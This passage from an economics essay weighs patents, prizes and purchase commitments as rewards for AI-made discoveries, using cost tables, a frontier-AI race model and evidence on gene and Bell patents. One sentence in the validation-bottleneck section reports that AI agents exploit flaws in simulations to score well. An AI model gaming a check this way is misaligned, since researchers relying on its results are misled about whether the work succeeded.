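Roin also doubts that prices would always fall to cost without patents, because competitors may still lack the owner's trade secrets or face large fixed costs of production. Kremer proposed patent buyouts in 1998, but two years later he and Rachel Glennerster favoured advance purchase commitments for vaccines against tropical diseases. Roin notes that one of their reasons was that vaccines are hard to make and take a long time to get approved, so competition might be weak even if anyone were free to make them.

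A patent also gives the company some bargaining power. Once a company has done the research, the government may be tempted to pay too little for it, a danger Kremer says Wright had already raised. A company with a patent can refuse a poor offer, and the two sides can renegotiate as they learn more about the invention's value. Roin concludes that patents may be better than prizes even when the government can work out the right reward.

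His argument is strongest where one government buys a product for nearly everyone. It is much weaker for patients in poor countries, or for users of a new industrial material, which no health insurer buys. It also assumes that the company has a valid patent, and it may not have one if an AI system made the discovery alone.

In *A Patent and a Prize*, Hylton (2023) proposes giving the inventor both a patent and a prize. The prize would roughly equal what consumers gain from the invention, so that the inventor's total reward matched the benefit to society. Hylton argues that this would also protect against officials who pay inventors too much or too little. In the drug example, the company would earn $1.6 billion from sales and receive a prize of $0.8 billion. It would then develop the drug even if doing so cost $2.0 billion, which a patent alone could not cover.

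But the price would stay at $60, so 40 million people would still go without the drug. If the drug cost only $1.0 billion to develop, the company would have developed it anyway, and the prize would just add $0.24 billion in tax costs. Two decades earlier, Shavell and van Ypersele had ranked this combination above a patent alone but below an optional prize, because the government could pay some inventors slightly more to give up their patents, which would remove the deadweight loss. Anyone who prefers Hylton's scheme therefore has to think that officials' mistakes and abuses would do more harm than the high prices do.

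### Three questions for a funder

Maurer and Scotchmer argue that economists can compare these mechanisms only within a particular research setting. Clancy and colleagues offer a practical way to do this. They leave patents out and assume that the public should pay for the research, then ask whether the funder can state the problem, specify what would count as a solution, and identify the people most capable of finding one.

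The last column of the table lists the mechanisms that make the most use of what the funder knows.

| Can state the problem? | Can specify a solution? | Can identify capable performers? | Best starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | No | Tax credits for research; building up a field by training people and creating shared resources |
| No | Not applicable | Yes | Grants that let researchers choose their topics; open-ended work in government laboratories |
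| Yes | No | No | A prize for the best entry |
| Yes | No | Yes | Research contracts; joint ventures; programmes whose managers direct several teams |
| Yes | Yes | No | A prize for meeting a fixed target; milestone payments; AMCs; subsidies per unit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Purchase contracts; grants for specific projects; loans |

A funder that knows more usually has more options. It has only tax credits and field building if it can't answer yes to any of the three questions, and it may still choose a prize even if it can answer yes to all of them.

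The second question is often the hardest to answer. Clancy and colleagues observe that a government may know that AI systems pose safety risks but be unable to say what a verifiably safe system would look like. It could pay researchers to work on the problem, but it could not offer a prize for meeting a fixed target.

Even a clear target doesn't guarantee success. A 2007 US law required fuel suppliers to blend in growing amounts of biofuel. Corn ethanol producers already had a mature process and met the targets through 2022. Cellulosic ethanol, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants, still needed scientific advances, and its producers fell far short.

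The answers are only a starting point, because some capable teams cannot afford to wait for a prize. Milestone payments help by rewarding progress before the final result. Prizes also discourage rivals from sharing partial results, so a managed programme may work better when each team's progress would help the others.

### A vaccine, a theorem and an unforeseen material

The funder of an AI-designed vaccine can usually name the disease and the effectiveness it wants in trials, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. It may not know which of several AI developers or drug companies is most likely to succeed, which favours a prize, milestone payments or an advance market commitment (AMC). The AMC has the added advantage of a market test. If one company is clearly ahead, a purchase contract is also possible. Because the trials show how well the vaccine works, Weyl and Tirole's reasoning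 suggests that a high price is hardly needed to reveal its value.

A theorem can be an even clearer target. Mathematicians can state many open problems exactly, and a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a suitable formal language. The sponsor of a prize doesn't need to guess who will solve the problem. An AMC would make no sense because there are no units to buy, and theorems can't be patented. It is hard to decide how much to pay, because a theorem may be useful only to other mathematicians for decades, so there are no sales to help set the prize. A fixed prize also doesn't encourage theorems that nobody has thought to ask for.

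The new material is the hardest case. Suppose an AI system, while searching for better battery components, finds a compound that unexpectedly filters salt from seawater. Nobody could have offered a prize for it, because nobody had thought of looking for it there. Before the discovery, the funder could support such a search only through tax credits or, if it knew which teams were good, open-ended grants. Afterwards, it could still pay a reward based on sales, or buy the patent at a price set by an auction, as Kremer proposed.

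A patent needs no such foresight. The company can sell the material to whoever turns out to want it, and the price they pay shows how much they value it. So theory supports patents most strongly for discoveries that nobody foresaw. But the AI system may have supplied the whole idea for these discoveries, leaving no human inventor to name on the patent.

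## How large a reward do AI developers need?

A patent justifies the higher prices the public pays if it brings about an invention that would not otherwise exist. De Rassenfosse (2026) argues in *Patents after the Invention Machine* that AI weakens this justification. When a machine can produce candidate inventions cheaply and in bulk, many of them would appear even without patents. A patent on one of these gives its owner a larger reward than was needed to get the invention made, and the public still pays the higher price. De Rassenfosse makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where turning an idea into a product remains very expensive.

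Arti Rai, a law professor at Duke University, similarly argues in *The Reliability Response* that AI would undermine the basic case for patents if it made innovation dramatically cheaper relative to copying in every field. Drugs do not fit that description, because a company that copies a drug avoids most of the cost of testing it.

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, imagine a machine that invents at zero cost and ask whether a patent on the machine itself would repay its builder. They think this depends on how much the machine costs and how much its owner could earn from its inventions without patenting them. Letting the owner patent every invention would at some point give a far larger reward than necessary, but allowing no patents on the inventions might leave little reason to build the machine.

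They find a stronger case for patents when an invention needs further investment before anyone can sell it. Their evidence comes from the United States before 1980, when the government usually kept the patents on research it had funded and gave nobody an exclusive licence. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25% to 30% of the patents on federally funded inventions that the government let companies keep. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ownership, since companies had more reason to keep patents they already planned to use.

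Abbott (2023), the lawyer behind Thaler's test cases, puts more weight on the cost of the machine. Abbott argued in a statement to a US Senate subcommittee that patents on AI-generated inventions would make AI systems' output more valuable, so people would invest more in building and using the systems. The machine's owner may care a great deal about getting a patent, even if the machine itself is unlikely to, as the UK patent office had objected (*AI Invents—But Should It Get Patents, Too?*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2021).

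Abbott warned that refusing these patents threatened investment in future AI systems. US courts have applied the human-inventor rule since 2022, but AI developers have kept investing and have built much more capable systems. This only partly tests Abbott's argument, because companies can often name an employee who did enough to count as the inventor. They might pay less for AI if they could not patent what it helped them find.

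Abbott and de Rassenfosse both want drug companies to have a reason to pay for clinical trials. They disagree about inventions that are cheap to bring to market. For those, the reward developers need depends on how much the AI system cost and how many discoveries that cost is spread over.

### Adding up the costs

An AI developer that pays for everything itself breaks even if its average reward per successful discovery is

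F/N + d + t,

where F is the cost of building the AI system, N is the number of successful discoveries that share this cost, d is the cost of running the system and t is the validation cost. Both d and t are costs per success and include failed attempts. If a company tests ten drug candidates at $70 million each and one works, t is $700 million.

Suppose F is $10 billion, N is 1,000 and d is $10 million. Each success then has to cover $10 million of the system's cost. A drug with a validation cost of $700 million needs a reward of $720 million. A software method that can be validated with a quick computer check needs a reward of only $20 million.

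If the drug and the software method each have a private value of $1.6 billion, like the drug in the earlier example, a patent pays $880 million more than necessary for the drug. The software method needs only a $20 million incentive, so its patent pays 80 times what is necessary. If demand is also a straight line, the software patent would cause a deadweight loss of $0.8 billion. If the profits came in evenly over a 20-year patent, three months of protection would be enough. A $20 million prize would also be enough, at an extra cost of $6 million if each tax dollar costs society another 30 cents.

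These numbers seem to justify much shorter patents on AI-generated inventions, but de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman argue against treating them differently from human ones. Abbott also opposes separate standards, because companies would then choose between people and machines based on legal advantages rather than how well they invent. A special rule would also give companies a reason to exaggerate their employees' contributions.

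### When few discoveries share the cost

The table shows how the required reward changes with N. The other numbers stay the same.

| Successes that share the $10 billion | Share per success | Reward needed for a drug | Reward needed for a software method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 million | $1,710 million | $1,010 million |
| 100 | $100 million | $810 million | $110 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $720 million | $20 million |
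| 10,000 | $1 million | $711 million | $11 million |

If a developer has only ten successes, even a $1.6 billion patent is too small a reward for the drug, and the reward for the software method must exceed $1 billion. A developer that makes only drugs of this kind needs at least 12 successes to break even, and one that makes only software methods needs seven. Abbott's argument is therefore strong for a very expensive system that makes a few great discoveries, but weak for one that makes thousands.

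N is easy to overestimate. A system may propose millions of molecules, but only those that pass their tests count, and Tomašev and colleagues note that AI-generated ideas that look new often fail in practice. Rivals also divide the discoveries among themselves. If five developers each spend $10 billion on similar systems and split 1,000 discoveries equally, each has 200 successes and needs $50 million from each success to recover its spending. A single developer with all 1,000 would need $10 million from each. The $40 million difference pays for the four duplicate systems.

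The running cost d can also be large. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which took a large team of the most advanced AI agents to solve. They conclude that even in mathematics, someone has to decide how much an open problem is worth.

### How much do ordinary customers already pay?

So far the calculation has charged the whole cost of the system to its discoveries. But the same system may also write software and answer questions for millions of paying customers, and patents or prizes don't have to cover the part of F that those customers pay.

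Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. This was 1.72 times what the company spent on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the previous quarter, according to Sacra, a research firm. Anthropic mainly blamed the decline on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Over the first nine months of the year, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Its net loss was $104 billion, but about nine-tenths of that came from accounting charges on convertible notes and other financing.

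A developer in this position needs discoveries to pay for only a small part of F. If ordinary sales cover 90% of the $10 billion, discoveries have to cover only $1 billion. With ten successes, the reward needed falls from $1.71 billion to $810 million for a drug, and from $1.01 billion to $110 million for a software method. The $1.6 billion patent is enough for the drug if ordinary sales cover at least 11% of F.

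One company's results for nine months are limited evidence. Investors want a profit, the next system may cost much more, and competition could push down the price of AI services. Some of the revenue may also depend on patents. Customers who spent at least $100,000 over the previous year brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and some of them presumably use AI to develop products they hope to patent. If they could no longer patent those products, they might buy less. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that AI developers need a patent on every discovery to build their systems.

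### The validation bottleneck

For the drug, validation accounts for $700 million of the $720 million, so a cheaper clinical trial would lower the required reward far more than a cheaper AI system would. Tomašev and colleagues call this the validation bottleneck and expect AI to shift the backlog to the laboratory, where equipment, materials and volunteers remain scarce.

Some of the limits have little to do with money. Drug trials need human volunteers, and AI may make it harder to recruit them by designing treatments for ever smaller groups of patients. Ethical rules allow doctors to assign patients to treatments at random only when experts are uncertain which is better. It takes years to learn whether a drug for a chronic disease is safe and effective, even if a computer designed it quickly. Testing a drought-resistant crop requires growing it for one or more seasons in different climates.

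Simulations can weed out bad ideas, but Tomašev and colleagues warn against accepting them as proof. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at exploiting their flaws to score well. Hospital records and other existing data can suggest that a treatment works, but the patients who received it may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

Mathematics and theoretical computer science have moved faster partly because computers can check proofs. Validation costs can also fall in other fields, as the cost of reading a human genome has. AI could find suitable trial volunteers in medical records, reject weak drug candidates before trials and run automated laboratories. In the earlier example, raising the success rate from one candidate in ten to one in five would cut t to $350 million and the required reward to $370 million, but producing twice as many candidates of the same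 quality would not reduce either.

The $700 million figure is uncertain. It is close to Mulcahy and colleagues' median, but their mean would raise the required reward to $1.33 billion. The higher estimate that Tomašev and colleagues cite would raise it to $2.62 billion, so a patent worth $1.6 billion would not be enough. Both estimates include early research that AI might make cheaper, so they overstate t somewhat.

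The bottleneck also limits N. If trial sites can test only enough candidates to yield 20 new drugs during the life of a $10 billion AI system, each drug's share of the cost is $500 million, no matter how many molecules the system can design.

### When publication makes a drug unpatentable

A company that pays for trials needs some way to stop competitors from selling the drug as soon as it has been shown to work. A patent can do this, but it can cover only something new. AI systems could remove that protection by publishing a great deal, because whatever is already public counts as "prior art" and is no longer new.

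Suppose an AI system posts a list of ten million molecules online. Years later, a company suspects that one of them treats a disease. If the list counts as prior art, the company can't patent the molecule. It might still patent the new use, but such patents usually give weaker protection. If competitors could then sell the drug without repeating the trials, the company would have little reason to spend $700 million on them, and the molecule might never become a medicine.

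In principle, a bare list of molecules shouldn't block a patent on one of them if the list doesn't tell a skilled chemist how to make it. But Lisa Ouellette, Victoria Fang and Nicholas Ouellette warn in *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?* that AI will lead patent offices to make more mistakes, both by granting patents that explain too little and by refusing others because of earlier AI-written documents that do not really disclose the invention. Examiners work under tight deadlines and often put more effort into deciding whether an invention is new than into judging how well a document describes it, according to Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

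Villasenor (2023) proposed narrowing the definition of prior art. A document that a computer wrote to pre-empt later patents would not count as a publication if it had no substantial connection to human understanding of its contents. This would keep mass-produced lists from blocking patents on later drugs, although courts would have to decide how much human understanding is enough.

Patents on untested ideas can cause similar harm. Rai worries that AI will flood the system with speculative ideas, and that patents granted on them without enough scrutiny will deter other people from pursuing them (Duke Law, 2025). In *Science*, Freilich and Rai argued that AI drug companies patent molecules too early, before testing them. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) disputes this. Applicants for drug patents do not have to disclose how they found the molecule, so Freilich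 and Rai could not look for AI-made drugs directly and started instead with companies that market themselves as exclusively AI drug developers. Their results may therefore reflect the habits of those companies rather than the effects of AI.

A valid patent may also protect less than it used to. Quinn (2026), in *AI and Drug Patents*, describes "super-fast followers", competitors that quickly analyse a published invention and file patents on related candidates. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, long before most drugs finish their trials. A follower still has to pay for its own trials, so it can't undercut the original company the way a copier could. But it can take some of the market, which lowers the first drug's private value.

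Patent law also refuses protection for anything that would have been obvious to an ordinary researcher in the field. In *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott says that where researchers routinely use AI, patent offices should ask what would be obvious to a researcher with the same tools. More inventions would fail this test as the tools improve, and Abbott thinks this could eventually end patents as they now exist.

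This would be a good way to prevent a windfall from the software method, but it could be a disaster for the drug, because the test is based on how hard the molecule was to think of and not on how much it costs to validate. A molecule that any chemist's AI system could suggest in an afternoon may still need $700 million of trials.

New drugs in the United States get roughly five years of protection even without a patent. If the drug earned its $1.6 billion evenly over 12 years on the market, five years would bring in about $670 million, slightly less than the $720 million needed. The real shortfall would probably be larger because sales usually build up slowly. A longer period of protection could make up the difference, and only companies that had completed the trials would receive it.

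### The danger of paying for speed

An unnecessarily large reward wastes money, and it may also be dangerous if it goes only to whoever finishes first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three AI developers, from a system that can automate the engineering of AI models to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The "prize" is commercial leadership, not an inducement prize, but leadership would be worth more if the winner could also patent most of the discoveries that followed.

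Each of the three developers in the model decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning the prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the value of all three companies, and the developer bears only part of that added risk. When they race, the developers spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that maximised their combined value would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

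In the main version of the model, the prize makes up half of the total value at stake. If it made up a quarter, and everything else stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it made up three-quarters, the chance would rise to 81%.

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the advantage of arriving early so that racing developers would choose the 18 months, which makes that figure an assumption, while the 69 months is a result of the model.

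The model also assumes that each developer keeps the same research share throughout, spends 5% of its computing power on safety and gives no weight to revenue from customers during the race. Delay helps because it leaves more time to learn how to make AI safe. If safety research taught the developers nothing, even the common rule would not slow them down. The model leaves out what the public would lose by waiting another 51 months for the benefits of more capable AI, and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone except the developers.

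When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, racing adds 21 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule, down from 69 in the main version. The prize also explains less of this difference, 44% instead of 65%. Its share depends on whether Gan removes the prize before or after making developers count the full risk of their own research, so these percentages are averages over both orders.

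In this model, a large reward doesn't have to speed up the race. Each developer has some value that it keeps whether or not it wins, as long as there is no catastrophe. Tripling this value would reduce the prize's share of the total from half to a quarter and lower the risk to the same 49%. The danger comes from money that only the leader can get. Patents and typical inducement prizes also pay only the first to succeed, but each covers a single discovery. They would add much more to the race if one developer could expect to win nearly all of them.

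## What do patents do to the spread of gains and to later research?

In the United States since the Second World War, consumers have received most of the gains from new technology, and the companies that introduced it have kept only a small share. But a small share of the gains from thousands of discoveries could make the owners of an AI developer extremely rich. A patent owner can also decide who may build on the invention. Some studies find this holds back later research and others find no effect, depending on the technology, who owns the rights and how easily others can get access.

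### How much innovators keep

William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits are what a company earns by innovating, beyond a normal return on its investment. Company accounts don't list them separately, so Nordhaus inferred them from how prices and profits moved with productivity. Higher productivity would widen the gap between prices and costs if innovators kept the gains. Quick copying by rivals would make prices fall almost as fast as costs, which is roughly what happened in US businesses outside farming.

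The 2.2% figure combines two estimates. Innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and this share shrinks by about 20% a year as other companies catch up. Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year forever, and the innovator's part starts at $7 a year and shrinks at that rate. If we discount future money at 9% a year, society's savings are worth about $1,110 today and the innovator's part is worth about $24, or 2.2% of those savings. A lower discount rate would make the innovator's share smaller, because society's gain lasts much longer.

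In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the estimates to major industries and again concluded that innovators capture only a tiny fraction of the gains. In 2026, Clancy and colleagues still relied on the 2004 figure to argue that markets underfund innovation.

However, the figure is an average over all productivity growth, and much of that growth came from better management, public research and other sources that nobody could have patented. A company with a strong patent captures far more. If the drug in the earlier example has a 20-year patent and demand never changes, the company gets just over half of the drug's total benefit, discounted at the same 9% rate. Nordhaus's result may therefore mostly reflect how few innovations have protection as strong as a drug patent, and it doesn't show that patents leave nearly everything to the public.

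### Owners and employees

Some of the money from a patent goes to employees rather than owners. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) used tax records to compare what happened to pay and profits at small US companies whose first patent application was initially allowed and at similar companies whose application was initially rejected.

For the fifth of patent applications that looked most valuable in advance, approval raised the company's surplus (pay plus profits) by about $12,400 per employee a year. Average pay rose by $3,700, so workers got about 30 cents of each extra dollar. Patents that looked less valuable had no detectable effect on surplus or pay.

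Some workers gained much more than others. Among employees who had been at the company since the patent application, pay rose by $7,800 a year, or 61 cents for every extra dollar of surplus per worker. Most of this increase went to people in the top half of the company's pay scale, and men gained more than women. Starting pay for new hires did not rise.

Kline and colleagues think companies share the money to keep experienced employees, because replacing one costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year. If they are right, senior researchers at an AI developer could demand a large share today, but would lose bargaining power if AI systems learned to do their work. The 30% figure may also not apply to a large developer, because the median company in the study had 17 employees and the sample excluded companies with revenue of $100 million or more.

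### Why a small share can still be a fortune

Suppose an AI developer makes many discoveries like the software method in the previous section, each worth $3.2 billion to society. It captures Nordhaus's 2.2% of that value, or about $70 million per discovery. As before, the AI system costs $10 billion to build and $10 million to run for each success. The last column divides the rest of the social value equally among the world's 8 billion people.

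| Successful discoveries | Developer's income | Developer's costs | Developer's profit | Gain per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $7 billion | $11 billion | −$4 billion | $39 |
| 1,000 | $70 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $391 |
| 10,000 | $704 billion | $110 billion | $594 billion | $3,912 |

With 1,000 discoveries, the public gets almost 98% of the social value, or about $390 per person. If employees receive 30% of the developer's $50 billion profit and 100 people own half of the company, each of those owners gains about $176 million.

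The developer needs about 166 discoveries to break even. After that, its profit grows faster than the number of discoveries, because the cost of the AI system is spread over more of them. Ten times as many discoveries bring in almost 12 times the profit. Stronger patent protection would raise profit even more. If patents let the developer keep 10% of the value of 1,000 discoveries, its profit would be $300 billion.

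The equal division in the last column overstates how evenly the gains spread, since people who cannot afford a product gain little from it until the price falls. Control over research is also at stake. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that AI systems that carry out research on their own could concentrate scientific power. A developer that owned many important discoveries could influence what others could study or make from them.

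### Genes behind a contract

A patent doesn't have to block later research. Suppose one company has the rights to a gene and another thinks of a diagnostic test that uses it. If the test is worth more than it costs to develop, both companies can profit by agreeing on a licence. With perfect information and costless negotiation, they would always reach an agreement.

The economist Heidi Williams tested whether this happens in practice in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). Celera, a private company, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. The public project released its data for anyone to use. Celera published its draft in 2001 but used contracts to restrict the use of 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could study these genes for free, but companies needed a licence to develop products from them. The restrictions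 on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 it had sequenced them all.

Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for Celera's data, even though they knew it would soon be free. Yet by 2009, only 3.0% of Celera's genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Scientists had also published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the others.

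Part of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately started with some genes known to matter in disease. Williams therefore followed each gene over time and found that research on it increased when the restrictions ended. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier research on the genes did not predict which group a gene would fall into. The second group soon attracted as many new papers each year as the first, but through 2009 scientists still knew less about its links to disease and other traits. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

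Researchers may have moved to other genes, in which case science as a whole lost less. The study also doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. After Celera entered the race, the public project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003. Williams concludes only that, once Celera had entered, paying it a lump sum and making the genes free to use might have been better than letting it charge for access.

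### Genes with a patent

Celera's restrictions came from contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, studied actual gene patents and found no important average effect on later scientific research or commercial investment.

Sampat and Williams first showed that companies had tended to patent genes that already looked valuable. Those genes would probably have attracted more research anyway, so a simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would be misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. An applicant who happens to get a lenient examiner is more likely to receive a patent, for reasons unrelated to the gene.

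An average can hide cases in which a patent did a lot of harm. The study also compares patents with failed applications, and patent offices usually publish both, so it provides little evidence about what would have happened if companies had kept the genes secret.

US studies of gene patents have found different effects on testing and on research. In a 2001 survey described in *Continental drift?*, an article on European genetic testing laboratories, 53% of US laboratories said that a patent had led them to decide against developing or performing a test. Other US studies found that patents rarely hampered research. Both findings can be true, because if a laboratory stops offering a test that another company has patented, patients may have fewer places to get it even though nobody has abandoned any research.

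Exclusive rights might even help a test reach patients. *Sorry you asked?* (2024), a review of court battles over what can be patented, cites a correlation between whether a licence was exclusive and how quickly it brought in revenue. That evidence is indirect, and companies may seek exclusive rights mainly for the tests closest to market. In 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled in a case against Myriad Genetics that companies could not patent DNA just because they had isolated it from the body.

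### When courts remove patents

Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found a much larger effect across technologies in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015). They studied more than 1,300 Federal Circuit rulings on whether patents were valid. The court assigns judges to cases roughly at random, and some judges invalidate patents more readily than others. This let Galasso and Schankerman separate the effect of losing a patent from the effect of the invention's own qualities.

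When the court invalidated a patent, later patents cited it about 50% more often. The increase occurred in computers, electronics and medical instruments, with no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. It came entirely from cases in which a large company lost a patent and small companies then built on the invention.

Someone thought these patents worth litigating in an appeals court, so they were not typical. The method also measures the effect only for borderline patents, on which judges might have disagreed. And a citation doesn't mean that anyone brought a product to market. According to Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014), early research relied mostly on such intermediate measures.

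A 1956 antitrust settlement with the US government created an unusually large experiment by requiring the telephone monopoly Bell to license all its existing patents, about 7,800, without royalties. Many were useful well outside telecommunications, since Bell's researchers had also invented the transistor. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues compared Bell's patents with others of the same age and technical field that had been cited about as often before the lawsuit.

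In the first five years, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for much of the increase, which occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own manufacturing company, so rivals that made telephone equipment had few customers even though they could use Bell's inventions for free.

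The settlement also kept Bell out of most other industries, so some companies may have invested more because they no longer feared competition from Bell. The 17% could include this effect. We also can't learn from this episode how free licensing affects the incentive to invent, because Bell had already made these inventions when it lost the right to charge for them. As a regulated monopoly, it could also recover research costs through telephone charges.

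### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that Celera controlled access to the data, and researchers had to accept its terms before they could look at it. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Anyone can read a patent, though, and many academics carry on with their research even when a patent covers their work. Celera's contracts could therefore discourage researchers whom a patent would not have stopped.

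The timing of licence negotiations also matters. A company that asks for a licence before starting its research can still walk away, but once it has spent the money, the owner of the original invention can demand more. Williams cites research finding that only 23% of licensing agreements in chemicals and pharmaceuticals came before the invention. Asking early is also risky, because the company has to explain its idea to an owner that might copy it. This was a realistic fear with Celera, which was developing its own genetic products.

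Negotiation becomes harder when a product depends on many patents. If an electronic device needs 20 patented inventions, each with a different owner, and each negotiation has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all 20 succeed is 36%. A drug usually needs far fewer licences, which may explain why Galasso and Schankerman found no effect for drugs. Small companies also tend to have fewer patents to offer in exchange, so they may find it harder to reach a deal with a large patent owner.

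The Bell case also partly fits this pattern. Bell, a large company, owned the patents, and small companies benefited from their release, but only where Bell no longer controlled their access to customers.

### Patents in the laboratory

Real patents involve so many complications that some researchers have used experiments instead. In *Promoting Intellectual Discovery* (2009), Debrah Meloso, Jernej Copic and Peter Bossaerts compared patents with a market. Their participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack of limited size. Such puzzles are easy to state but hard to solve because there are so many possible combinations.

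Under the patent system, the first person to find the best combination of items won the whole reward. Under the market system, everyone began with tradable shares in every item. Shares in the items in the best combination paid out at the end, and the rest became worthless. Someone who had worked out part of the answer could profit by buying the right shares, and other people could pick up clues from the resulting price changes. More participants found the solution under the market system than under the patent system.

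The market has an advantage in this setting because a person who expects to finish second still has a reason to keep working. But the experiment's organisers already knew the answer and every item that might be part of it. For a real discovery, someone would have to decide which shares to issue before anyone knew what the discovery would contain. The experiment also had no equivalent of a clinical trial, which a company might not pay for if the returns went to everyone who held the right shares.

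Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025), in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, looked more directly at later discoveries. They had groups of four people hunt for treasure on a board of hexagons, only 5% of which held treasure, always in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320 points, and the other two were worth 80 each. Each round, players learned the cost of a search, from 5 to 35 points, and decided whether to search. They could see where others had found treasure but not where others had searched and found nothing. In half the groups, whoever found the first treasure in a cluster had the sole right to search around it.

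In theory, this protection should have made people search about 20% more often for first treasures, because the finder could count on getting the other two. People searched for first treasures in 60% of turns with protection and 53% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Protection did reduce searches for the remaining treasures, from 90% of turns to 78%.

Lampert and colleagues suggest that people care more about how often they succeed than about how much they win, so raising the reward for a rare success has little effect. When they had people play alone, lowering the value of the first treasure from 320 to 260 points made no significant difference either.

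Protection did make searching more efficient. Players needed about 7 searches per treasure, down from 8.4, because they wasted less effort digging in the same places. Lampert and colleagues propose keeping this advantage by other means, such as a market where companies sell information about their failed research.

Previous experiments are inconclusive. Lampert and colleagues cite two in which protection reduced both the number and quality of innovations, and two in which it had little or no effect. Players in the treasure hunt could not license their discoveries, which is how a patent owner would normally let others continue the search.

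The players in this experiment were also human. When Lampert and colleagues simulated fully informed players who always maximised their expected winnings, protection increased the total number of treasures found. AI agents that calculate the expected return on each search might behave more like the simulated players. If so, stronger protection could encourage an AI developer to look for first discoveries, even though it had little effect on people.

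### A developer with thousands of patents

Bell is the closest precedent for an AI developer with thousands of patents in many fields. Bell and the court cases suggest that such a developer could hold back small companies, especially in computing and electronics. This could happen even in industries where the developer sold nothing. Celera's contracts suggest that sharing discoveries only with customers who accept the developer's terms can leave a lasting gap in research, even if the restrictions last only a year or two.

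If one developer owned all 20 inventions in the electronic device, a manufacturer would need to negotiate only once, with a 95% chance of success. Concentrated ownership can therefore make licensing easier. But if that negotiation failed, the manufacturer would lose access to all 20 inventions.

Nordhaus's 2.2% is much less certain to apply to AI-made discoveries. It comes from an economy in which rivals could usually imitate a new technology within a few years. A developer with a long lead and strong patents might keep a much larger share of the gains, while competition among several similar AI systems could push that share below 2.2%.

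The owners in the studies of later research also could not think of every use for their inventions. Celera's scientists did not know how to develop all the products that its genes made possible, so keeping other people out meant that some were never developed. An AI developer could have its system look for products based on its own inventions. Society might then lose fewer inventions, but one company would own more of them. Outsiders would also have more reason to hide their ideas from the developer, since its AI system might copy a promising one within days.

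Faster research makes a 20-year patent more restrictive, too. If each improvement on an invention takes two years and makes the next one possible, the patent covers ten rounds of improvement. If AI shortens each round to three months, the patent covers 80. Some rivals could use AI to find a way around the patent, but the rest would need the owner's permission in every round.

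## What did inducement prizes achieve before AI?

Inducement prizes have been good at attracting people to a problem. Entrants have often spent far more than the prize was worth, and medals have sometimes attracted them better than money. It is much less clear how many extra inventions resulted. A prize could also reward inventors without giving them a patent's control over later research, but most sponsors have let winners keep their patents.

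### The longitude prize

In July 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. To earn the full sum, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree, or about 56 kilometres at the equator, after a voyage to the West Indies. Sailors could already tell local noon from the sun, so a clock that still showed the time at home would solve the problem. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so the clock could be wrong by at most two minutes at the end of the voyage. Over six weeks, that meant gaining or losing no more than about three seconds a day.

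Large rewards had failed before. Khan (2015) notes in *Inventing Prizes* that Spain, Venice and Holland had all spent heavily on the problem and eventually given up.

John Harrison, a clockmaker with little schooling, took one of his early clocks to Lisbon in 1737. According to History Today's *Longitude*, newly found documents suggest that the clock arrived with a very large error. Historians had assumed that it kept good time, and wondered why Harrison then spent another 24 years on research before competing for the prize.

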